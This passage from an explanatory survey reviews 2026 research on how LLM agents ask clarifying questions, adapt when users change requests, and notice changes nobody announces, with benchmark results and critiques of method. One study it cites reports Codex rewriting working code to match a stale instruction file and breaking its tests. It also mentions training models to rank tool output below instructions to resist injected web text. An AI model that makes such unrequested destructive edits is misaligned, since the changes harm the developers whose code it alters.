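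CLARITI's reward was the average of four scores, which measured whether its questions avoided asking for facts already in the report, whether they were specific to that report, whether the user could answer them, and how much the requested information usually mattered.

On 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's questions. It fixed 41.6% with the complete reports, so CLARITI's questions recovered three-quarters of the loss from missing information. With questions from GPT-5, a much larger model, the agent fixed 35.6%, only three fewer bugs than with CLARITI's, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report compared with CLARITI's 3.0.

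Success fell to 24.4% without the reward for answerable questions and to 32.0% without the reward for important ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions hurt by cluttering the agent's working material. The evidence is mixed, because a smaller version of GPT-5 asked an equally low share of answerable questions and still raised success to 29.6%. Even the fully trained CLARITI got answers to only 37% of its questions, or about one in each set of three.

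Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a question when its answer made the user's true goal more probable in the model's estimate. During training, the researchers had the goal in writing. They calculated the reward as

average log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log *P*(goal | conversation),

where each average is over the words, or parts of words, in the written goal. If their typical probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the reward is ln(0.25/0.20), or about 0.22. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question whose answer makes the true goal less probable earns a negative reward. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise the model could have earned a high reward by always asking the user to say more.

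The trained model asked questions on behalf of five agents doing customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. That average gives the 50 airline tasks the same total weight as the 115 shop tasks, and the gain was larger for the airline. Counting every task equally reduces the improvement from 3.7 points to about 2.6.

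CLARITI's much larger improvement doesn't make it the better method, because the agents working with the information-gain model had less to gain from the missing information. When Deng and colleagues gave one of these agents the user's full intentions, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18.0%. With the trained questioner it reached 17.8%, so the agent still failed more than four times out of five even though it got nearly all the benefit that the missing information could provide.

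Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train a model on HiL-Bench. The model received 0.3 for each question about an unresolved blocker and lost 0.1 for any other question. At the end, it received a further reward for the share of blockers it had found. Even without that final reward, asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of concerning an unresolved blocker. The training therefore gives the user's attention a fixed weight. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with code repairs.

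*CLEAT* (2026), a newer training method, also tests whether an agent can tell when it has enough information. When instructions were vague, its agent asked 86% of the time. Across both vague and complete instructions, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time.

### Users who always know the answer

Nearly all the users in these experiments are simulated. Pu and colleagues' simulated user can consult the complete instruction, while the one in HiL-Bench replies with either the exact missing detail or "irrelevant question". They reply at once and never lose patience. Real customers on Extreme Programming projects sometimes had to consult several people before they could answer. Wang and colleagues account for slow replies in a calculation but did not test them with people.

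Simulation can also make an agent's job harder. HiL-Bench's simulated user rejects questions that are too broad, whereas a colleague may work out what the agent needs from a vague question.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in 165 customer-service tasks with 451 people and compared their behavior with that of 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

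Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points, more than twice the improvement from information-gain training. Deng and colleagues used the same kind of simulated user with and without their trained questioner, so the improvement may be real, but its size could be quite different with real customers.

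There is less evidence of what people think of the questions themselves. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) asked computing students to compare questions from a specially trained model with those from one without that training. The students preferred the trained model's questions for precision in 68 of 100 cases, but they had not delegated any work of their own.

Zhou and colleagues' participants did deal with an agent, but they were playing customers from written instructions. They had the answers in front of them and were at the screen when each question arrived.

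## Whether agents drop the old goal when told of a change

In the experiments on asking, the simulated user wanted the same thing throughout, and the agent only had to find out what it was. When the user changes the request, the agent must also stop acting on the old one, which may already have shaped a half-filled form, a draft and the agent's own notes. If the director now wants only European sales, adding a European table doesn't help much if the summary still gives worldwide totals.

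### A message 60% of the way through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test of this with 165 tasks on working copies of five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. A language model rewrote each request in three ways. To test additions, it left out a detail; to test corrections, it put in a wrong one, such as the wrong date or product; and to test withdrawals, it put in an extra condition. A later message from the user restores the original request, so the original answer is still right.

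The researchers first let the agent carry out the faulty request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. For comparison, they scored the run without the message against the user's final request. Their counts of successful tasks give the following results.

| Success without → with the message | Addition | Correction | Withdrawal |
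|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Corrections give the clearest result. An agent that carries out the wrong request perfectly still fails, so hardly any run succeeded without the correction message. Opus succeeded in 54% of tasks when it received the message, so it abandoned the wrong detail in about half of them. Withdrawals make less difference because an agent that obeys an unnecessary condition sometimes gets the right answer anyway. For example, the cheapest red jacket in a shop may also be the cheapest jacket.

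Most of the successes came soon after the message. When the change was an addition, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty, while Sonnet had completed about 40% and 44%. The tasks are short, so we can't infer from these results how quickly an agent would adapt in the middle of a six-hour job.

The message rarely made an agent fail a task that it would otherwise have completed. This happened in one to five tasks per model with additions, none to two with corrections, and five to ten with withdrawals. The low figure for corrections means little, since there were at most eight successes that could have become failures. With withdrawals, Mistral Large 3 failed ten of the 21 tasks it had completed without the message, while Opus failed only six of 50. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing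 twice.

One of the map tasks shows that an agent can read a message and still fail to act on it. The user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, and added partway through that the trip would start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

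Zou and colleagues also tested messages at other points in the run, and report that weaker models adapt less well when the message comes late. This finding is hard to rely on because their published results repeat the same rows of figures under different models' names.

### What a correction costs

Even with the message, Opus failed almost half of the tasks. Some of these may be tasks that Opus can't do even with the right request from the start, but Zou and colleagues didn't include runs that would show this. They compared only runs that got the message with runs that never did, which isn't enough to establish their claim that the handling of interruptions is "a persistent bottleneck".

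*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on two versions of 24 tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey. In one version, the agent had the right information from the start. In the other, it started with one outdated fact and received an explicit correction when it first used that fact. Both versions had the same final requirements.

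Of the 360 model–task pairs, 52 succeeded only with the right information from the start and 20 succeeded only with the correction. The models attempted each version once, so luck accounts for some of the changes in both directions. The net loss was 32 pairs, or 9%. The difference seems too lopsided to be luck, but the loss is modest for a change of information. It might be larger if the correction came later, since the agent had barely begun to use the outdated fact when it was corrected.

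### Tying the change to a stage of the work

A message at the 60% mark can reach one agent while it is comparing flights and another, on the same task, while it is still trying to enter the date. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore delivers each change when the agent reaches a milestone, a stage that any successful attempt at the current request must pass through. If the request is for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles, the first milestone might be searching for such flights and seeing the results. A language model checks after each action whether the agent has reached the milestone.

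On a sample of tasks, agents reached the first milestone on average 57% of the way through the work on the initial request, close to InterruptBench's 60%. But the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points, and in almost half of the tasks, the earliest and latest agents to reach the milestone were more than 40 points apart. So 60% is a reasonable average, but using it makes comparisons between agents less fair.

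DynaRev has 181 tasks on live websites and uses three kinds of change. After seeing daytime flights, the user might add a requirement ("Only consider nonstop flights") or replace one ("Actually, choose an overnight flight instead"). The third kind replaces a requirement only if a condition holds. For example, the user might accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more, so the agent has to compare prices to find out which flight the user wants.

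| Model | Requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met | Changes acted on within three actions | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 42.5% | 69% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70% | 43.1% | 67% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 36.5% | 68% | 44 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60% | 39.2% | 68% | 51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60% | 28.2% | 69% | 25 |

Acting promptly on a change was only weakly linked to satisfying it. When Opus acted on a change within three actions, it met 68% of the requirements involved, compared with 63% when it didn't. In one failure the researchers describe, an agent correctly worked out that the user's condition held and found the cheaper option this allowed, then chose a more expensive one. A user who sees an agent start to act on a change therefore can't conclude that the final result will be right.

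The changes may not have caused these low success rates. For 30 tasks with added requirements, Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents the full request at the start. Receiving it in stages improved the result in 48 of the 150 model–task pairs, worsened it in 42 and left it unchanged in 60. Agents usually needed more actions when the request came in stages, but on average their results were hardly worse.

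That comparison covers only additions, where the agent has no old requirement to drop. The evidence on replacements is only indirect. DynaRev draws its tasks from two older collections. All five models scored lower on replacements than on additions in the easier collection, but higher in the harder one. The tasks differed too, so DynaRev does not show whether replacing a requirement is harder for agents than adding one. Its ranking of the models may also be biased, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the highest rate of full success, helped construct the tasks, judged the milestones and marked the answers.

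### Requirements added, replaced and withdrawn

A test called IntentFlux puts much more pressure on agents to drop old requirements. It comes from a different group, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, who treat a request as a set of requirements, *G*, that the user can change in three ways:

- Adding *g* changes *G* to *G* ∪ {*g*}.
- Withdrawing *g* changes *G* to *G* \ {*g*}.
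- Replacing *g* with *g*′ changes *G* to (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}.

Suppose a user asks for a sales report covering all regions, as a PDF. They then ask for figures in thousands, change "all regions" to "Europe", and drop the PDF requirement. The agent's goal should now be a sales report covering Europe, with figures in thousands.

The researchers start from an ordinary task with a known answer and work backward. The user first gives some requirements with a different value and later replaces it. The user also states extra requirements and later withdraws them. The researchers keep an extra requirement only if obeying it would change the mark, so an agent can't ignore the withdrawal and still score well. After the last change, the user asks for the answer without repeating what now applies.

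The main test has 125 tasks, including programming, math, database queries and summaries. The three difficulty levels allow up to one, three or five abandoned values per requirement, and the same number of withdrawn requirements. The table shows the share of tasks with a fully correct answer.

| Model | Final request given directly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
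| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

The drop may be even larger than it looks, because 42 of the 125 tasks ask for summaries or descriptions of data, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on any of these, even when it had the final request from the start. If Opus never did either, it went from solving 74 of the other 83 tasks to 23.

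Zhang and colleagues looked at individual conversations and found that agents often dropped what the user had withdrawn but failed for another reason. In tasks where the agent had to call a piece of software, a common mistake was to accept the new value but put it in the wrong field.

### Is the conversation simply too long?

Conversations with more changes are also longer, and models often do worse in long conversations. In the set the researchers used to calibrate the difficulty, conversations averaged 13 turns in the easy condition and 37 in the hard one. To test whether length explained the results, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message and then had the user confirm, turn after turn, that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as the ones with changes, and nearly as much text from the user.

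Counting partial credit, the model scored 0.778 when it got the request in a single message, 0.734 in the long conversation without changes, and 0.469 in the one with changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the overall loss. The 21 math problems were an exception, as their score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long conversation whether or not it included changes.

Still, the control doesn't isolate the effect of users changing their minds, because it gives the model the whole request at once, while in the other conversations the model has to assemble it from many messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) varied these factors separately on math problems. Accuracy fell as the user revised more details or switched tasks more often, but it also fell as the user revealed an unchanged request in more pieces.

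With two changes of each kind in one conversation, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on the math problems. The loss was often smaller when agents repaired real code, with GPT-5.5 falling from 86% to 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 staying at 76%. Perhaps these agents lose less because they can reread the code and run it again. Three other models fell to zero on the same repairs, but this is weak evidence about whether they dropped the old goal, because Tack and colleagues found that such agents used up their allowed tool calls exploring the code.

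### Why the old version comes back

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, examined the errors models make when information is updated. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a text that assigned a value to a variable and reassigned it several times, then asked for the current value. The model was nearly perfect on equally long texts without reassignments. On the texts with reassignments, it made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it gave one of the variable's old values.

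The model had kept the new value. In a related test with users' preferences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. When the model answered with an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%.

The fault seems to lie in how the model chooses between values, which depends partly on attention, the weight it gives to each earlier part of the text as it produces the next word. If *A*_old is the total weight on old values and *A*_current the weight on the current one, the share going to old values is

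*A*_old / (*A*_old + *A*_current).

If the user has changed their mind four times and the model gives all five values equal attention, the four old values together get 80% of it. In Qwen, the old values' share was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Shifting attention toward the current value fixed most of these errors in several model families, which is good evidence that attention is part of the cause.

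Newer models handle simple updates much better. After 256 old values, GPT-4o still answered 32 of 36 questions with an old value, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. But much stronger models often failed when the history was complicated. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 warehouse slots, and asked what was where at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Claude's replies hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they got a snapshot of the final state. These logs contain far more changes than most users would make, and working through them takes a lot of bookkeeping besides discarding old values.

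### One statement of what now applies

An agent could make such a snapshot for itself. The IntentFlux researchers built StateForge, in which a language model updates a list of current requirements after every user message. The model deletes whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. If the user drops the European market, for example, the plan to convert the figures to euros should go too. The agent reads the list just before the user's latest message.

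On conversations of medium difficulty, again counting partial credit, the results for Qwen3.5-122B were as follows.

| What the agent works from | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfect list | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. A perfect list, which the researchers supplied from the answer key, recovered less than half. So mistakes in the list explain only part of the problem. Even an agent told exactly what the user wants does much worse than one that never saw the earlier versions, most likely because the old requirements are still in the conversation and compete with the list, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

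The design of the list may not matter much. In a rerun, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two plain recaps of the conversation, using the same amount of computing for each. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences small enough to be chance. Two existing tools that shorten long conversations without working out which requirements still apply scored 0.354 and 0.392, close to the 0.367 for the conversation alone. A model with 9 billion parameters also maintained the list about as well as one with 122 billion.

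Rewriting also helped agents that were in the middle of a job. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues merged the user's accumulated instructions into one current request whenever a change arrived. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then met 72% of the requirements instead of 65%, and needed 45 actions instead of 50. Erasing the agent's record of its earlier work as well reduced the score to 66%. That record contains useful progress along with the outdated material, so throwing everything away isn't a good way to get rid of an old goal. (Restarting the browser was worse still, because the agent had to repeat work it had already done.)

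The user can also restate the request. In a set of live delivery and travel tasks, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when it got the final request directly, 0.594 when the user changed the request along the way, and 0.720 when the user changed it and then repeated the complete final request at the end. The gain was only in partial credit, since the agent fully completed 19% of the tasks in all three conditions. Even so, a user who now wants only European sales would do well to resend the whole request in its current form. This takes a minute, and the agent no longer has to work out which parts of the old request still apply.

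### When the old instruction stays on file

Written instructions help only while someone keeps them up to date. At the start of every session, coding agents read a file in which developers record how the project works. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads AGENTS.md. The developers then change the code and forget to update the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey in which 73.8% of such files in 441 company projects had never changed since they were added. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's own Codex project contained an instruction to update a document that the developers had already deleted.

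Xu and Wu wrote 40 small programs in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. For example, the file might tell agents to report progress with Python's "print" command, while all the existing code used Python's logging system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature to every program. In half of the runs, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency.

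| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with it | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that reported the conflict, with it | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 | 20 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, with it | 0 | 0 |

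Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code almost always noticed that the file and the existing code disagreed, but followed the file anyway. In one reply, it described the existing modules as going "against CLAUDE.md", as if the working code were the mistake. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and in 17 of them the program then failed its original tests.

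Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The explanation is plausible, and Codex's behavior fits it. The success of the extra sentence is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because an explicit order to follow the code would probably work whatever the reason for the original behavior.

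Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already found this pattern in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, where agents followed a written standard over code that contradicted it in all 39 trials, even when the standard called for the worse practice. Agents wrote the code the better way every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard and only good code to imitate, and never with a bad standard. In that experiment, deleting the file with the outdated standard would have been better than leaving it in place.

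But an agent can reasonably follow the file. Suppose a team decides to move from "print" to logging and updates the instruction file first. The file and the code again disagree, but this time the code is out of date. Xu and Wu tested only projects with an outdated file. If this team used their sentence, it would be telling agents to keep using "print".

The sentence tells the agent which source to follow, but someone who knows the project has to say which source is current. Claude Code's reports of the conflict are useful to that person, but in these unattended runs they came in the final reply, after the agent had written the code.

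## Changes nobody announces to the agent

In the tests of revised requests, the user always sent a message about the change. Outside a test, a user may change their mind and not think to tell the agent. A file or a flight can also change without either of them knowing. A contact channel doesn't help in these cases until something prompts the user or the agent to use it.

### Users who change their minds silently

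*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a test with simulated users who lose patience and change their minds without saying so. The tasks come from an online shop and from the customer service desks of a retailer and an airline. Each task begins with a flawed request, such as one that leaves out the price limit.

The standard user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question uses 2 points and each rejected proposal uses 4, while looking things up uses none. An agent without enough points for its next question must submit its best answer. It can therefore ask five questions, or make two rejected proposals and ask one question. If the agent would have to ask anyway after a rejection, a wrong proposal uses 4 + 2 = 6 points, compared with 2 for asking first. Counting patience alone, the agent should therefore ask first if its chance of being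 wrong is above one-third.

Some changes of mind have a 60% chance of happening when the user's patience drops to a set level. Others happen after the agent asks about something the user might reconsider. Methodical users reconsider after 20% of such questions, and users who rely on advice after 80%. Each change prompted by a question replaces one that might have happened later, so asking often can't push the number of changes above a fixed limit.

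In one episode from the shop, the user wants hair extensions and can change their mind twice.

| What happens | What the shopper now wants | Patience left |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper asks for 22-inch natural hair and mentions a budget without giving a figure | Natural hair, 22 inches, pack of 8, under $120 | 10 |
| The agent finds a product, then asks whether "natural" means uncolored and what the budget is; the shopper answers both | The same | 8 |
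| The question makes the shopper reconsider | The same, plus "quality materials" | 8 |
| The agent presses "Buy Now" on a page where it has nothing selected, and the shopper refuses | The same as in the last row | 4 |
| The agent goes back and selects the product; the shopper changes their mind again | 22 inches, pack of 8, under $120 | 4 |
| The agent presses "Buy Now" and the shopper accepts | The same | 4 |

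The agent never learned of either change. It succeeded because the second change only removed requirements, so a product chosen for the original request still qualified.

In an episode at the retailer, the agent's questions did reveal the changes. A customer asked to exchange a pillow, but the order listed a desk lamp, so the agent asked about it. The question prompted the customer to want to exchange an espresso machine and a laptop instead. When the agent tried to confirm the lamp, the customer corrected it. The customer then silently went back to the lamp, with a new replacement in mind, and corrected the agent again. After four questions, the agent made the right exchange. Few real customers would behave like this, but the test draws each new wish from a stored set of valid alternatives, some of which have little to do with the question.

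### What asking achieved

All the results in this table are for agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The shop's scores include partial credit.

| | Never asks | Best asking method | Never asks, wishes fixed | Best asking method, wishes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 53% | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| Retail service | 50% | 72% | 73% | 87% |
| Airline service | 47% | 59% | 57% | 63% |

Asking the user helped more when the user's wishes could change. In retail, for example, asking added 22 points when wishes could change and 13 when they couldn't. Zhang and colleagues tested ten asking methods with changes and only two without, but the pattern also holds for a single method tested under both conditions.

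Much of the retail gain came from letting the agent ask questions, which raised success from 50% to 68%. The best methods also kept a list of what the user currently wanted and checked proposals against it. But one method that chose its questions from a map of its own uncertainties scored 46% on the retail tasks, worse than never asking.

The user's behavior also made a large difference. With the same method of asking questions, retail agents succeeded 78% of the time with users who gave full answers and were extra patient, but only 43% of the time with users who dodged half of the questions.

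This is a severe test because the user answers a question according to their present wish and may change that wish immediately afterward, so the answer can be out of date before the agent uses it. In the main experiments, each user can change their mind once, and that change is due from the start. If the agent asks nothing, the change takes effect just before the user judges its first proposal, so the first sign of it is a rejection.

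The researchers also instruct the simulated user never to mention that its wishes have changed. Drift-Bench++ therefore shows how well an agent manages when it must start every useful exchange itself, but provides little evidence about settings where the user starts some of them too.

### How often the old goal explains a failure

When an agent fails after the user changes their mind, it may have pursued the old goal or done the job badly. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues take the failed episodes in which a change altered the right answer. They check each final answer against what the user wanted just before the last such change. Staleness is the share of these answers that would have satisfied that earlier wish.

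Suppose a shopper switches from black jeans to gray ones, but the agent still buys black. The failure is stale if the jeans are the right size and price. If they are the wrong size, the purchase meets neither the old request nor the new one, so the failure doesn't count as stale.

In web shopping, only about 4% to 10% of failures were stale, depending on the method, meaning that the old goal was enough to explain them. The rest would have been failures even if the shopper hadn't changed their mind. The agents may still have missed the change in those cases. The agent with the wrong size, for example, was also still looking for black jeans.

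Staleness was much higher at the customer service desks than in the shop. It ranged from 66% to 74% in retail and from 35% to 42% for the airline, across agents that never asked, asked freely, or used the most elaborate method. Retail agents did the work well when nothing changed, so a change of mind was often the only thing that went wrong. The low figure from the shop is therefore not evidence that stale goals rarely matter.

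In the retail episodes where the right answer changed, the most elaborate asking method reduced stale failures by about a third, from roughly 44% of episodes when the agent never asked to 29%. It reduced other failures by more than half, from about 23% to 10%. The agent therefore succeeded far more often, but stale goals remained the main reason for failure, and staleness, the share of failures that were stale, rose from 66% to 74%.

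### Sessions from a deployed agent

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, also looked for these problems in real use. They examined 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from a commercial agent that handles long tasks with tools such as a browser and files. Each session had at least two user messages, and two language models independently judged whether the later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which the two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some misalignment between the request and what the user wanted.

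That percentage covers only some of the 16,596 sessions and an even smaller share of the agent's total use, because it leaves out every task for which the user wrote only once. It also combines omissions and mistakes in the first message with later changes of mind, so it doesn't measure how often goals went stale. The judges could find only changes that showed up in a later message, so a user who changed their mind but silently accepted the wrong result would have looked satisfied.

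The misaligned sessions took more tool calls and received lower quality scores than matched sessions without misalignment. Outsiders can't check any of these findings. Company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the sessions or their analysis files, and they don't disclose the product's name or how the platform recorded users' intentions and scored the work.

### A file that changes after the agent reads it

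The facts an agent relies on can change without its knowledge, just as the user's wishes can. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a shop's files. The agent reads in a settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent doesn't see the edit. When it has to decide whether an order of 60 qualifies, it wrongly answers no because its working record still contains the old threshold.

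Liu and colleagues call an observation stale if it is still in the agent's record but no longer matches the source. If *o* is what the agent saw and read(*R*) is what it would get by rereading source *R* now, the observation is stale when *o* ≠ read(*R*). Here *o* is 100 and read(*R*) is 50. Unlike the definition of staleness in Drift-Bench++, this one doesn't depend on the user's goal.

To test how agents handle unannounced changes, the researchers built 40 tasks in which an agent answers a question from a set of documents. They replaced a fact in the documents with a false one, let the agent read it, and immediately restored the original. The agent should answer from the restored documents. When the documents never changed, all three models got all 40 answers right.

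| What happens after the document changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets no notice | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| It gets an alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| It must look at a before-and-after comparison | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A program called Concord repairs the agent's record | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alerts helped mainly when they led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. Concord links each observation to its source. When the source changes, Concord either corrects the old text or removes it and makes the agent reread the file, rather than relying on the agent to do so itself. It also used 46% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than the comparisons did.

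The perfect scores come from a narrow set-up. Concord's prototype detects only edits made through one particular editing tool, so it would miss a change that a colleague made to the settings file in an ordinary text editor. It also repairs only what the agent read. If the agent had already concluded "no free shipping" and put that into a plan or a summary, correcting the threshold to 50 would leave that conclusion in place.

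*EnvOS* (2026) found a similar gap between warning an agent and showing it the new value. In clinic-booking tasks, a detail changed after Claude Opus 5 had seen it. The model succeeded in none of 16 tasks without help, in 2 when reminded to check the source again, and in 15 when shown the updated value. Yet when approving insurance claims, the same model rechecked without a reminder and got all 10 right. An agent that rechecks in one kind of work may therefore not do so in another. The reason may be that people normally consult the current policy when approving a claim, but don't normally look up an appointment twice when booking it.

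Agents can also see signs of a change and misread them, so looking again helps little if the agent doesn't connect what it finds to its plan. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed something an agent's usual approach depended on, such as a tool's location, while keeping the goal the same. The agents often met evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and adapt. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying the same route after it had been blocked. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents had to report how their environment worked before and after a change, and in 36% of eligible episodes they gave the same account both times.

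### Changes during a month-long task

Much more can change during a task that lasts weeks. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, tests agents on 200 everyday tasks such as planning a trip, renovating a home or pursuing a rental dispute. The median task covers 29 simulated days. Of the 7,453 scripted events, 1,483 are silent changes, such as an airline marking a flight as delayed without telling the agent.

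The agent runs only when a message, a report from a service or a reminder starts it. An unannounced change does not start it, so the agent has to check for such changes the next time something else does. It must also recognize when the right response is to do nothing.

The score is the share of weighted checks an agent passes. Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models, with 32.5 out of 100, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with 21.1. The models passed 18.5% to 32% of the checks on whether they carried changes into their plans. The researchers conclude that agents routinely miss changes nobody announces.

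Agents probably do struggle with unannounced changes, but these scores don't isolate that problem. Claude Opus 5 passed 32% of the checks on carrying changes through, 31% of those on safety and privacy, and 28% of those on keeping records. It did badly on nearly everything, so it may have struggled with the changes for reasons other than their being unannounced. Running the same tasks with every change announced would help settle this. The researchers sorted the checks by keywords in their names and describe the categories as indicative rather than exact.

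The decline over time is clearer. Claude Opus 5 passed 52% of the stage-by-stage checks in the first third of a task and 38% in the last third, and the other six models declined by 10 to 15 points. Later checks may be harder, but an agent that loses track of its plan is also less likely to notice that a new fact contradicts it.

### What looking again can settle

An agent can discover a change without help if it can read a current record, as it can for the shipping threshold, a flight's status and the restated revenue for the quarterly report. The ask-or-guess rule also applies to rereading, but the burden is tiny. If there is a 1% chance that the revenue file has changed since the agent read it, and a wrong report costs $200, skipping the check costs $2 on average. Opening the file again might cost a few cents. The agent should reopen it just before sending the report, because an earlier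 check leaves more time for another change. If the figures have changed, the agent should redo whatever depended on the old ones.

The agent won't learn from rereading the revenue file that the user now wants European sales only. It might learn this from the user's inbox, if the director's email is there and the agent has access. But the email is evidence of what the director wants, and the user may be planning to talk the director out of it, so the agent still has to ask the user.

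Many changes require the agent to both check for itself and ask the user. It can find out that the finance department has restated revenue, but only the user can decide whether the report should use the new figures or match the ones investors have already seen.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) includes tasks of this type among 108 long jobs on a simulated computer. In one, an agent fills in an expense claim from receipts and bank records. A new email, which the agent can read, changes what the claim should contain. The task also contains an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the simulated user. The researchers report that agents missed information that arrived during the work and guessed instead of asking. The evidence on each point is limited, because only ten tasks change while the agent works and only six require it to ask a question. On the ten that change, Claude Opus 4.7 and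 GPT-5.5 earned about 45% of the available credit, not much below their 49% for all tasks.

The person who must decide may also be out of reach when the news arrives. In one task from *VibeLifeBench*, the agent helps Li Wei plan a family trip to Japan. It may book refundable flights and hotels within the budget on its own, but must ask before it cancels a confirmed booking, rearranges several days or spends more than 5,000 yuan at once. On April 26 Li Wei asks it to finish all the bookings that day, because she will be unavailable afterward. Over the next two days, forecasters go from unsure to confident that a typhoon will make landfall in the Kansai region during the family's stay.

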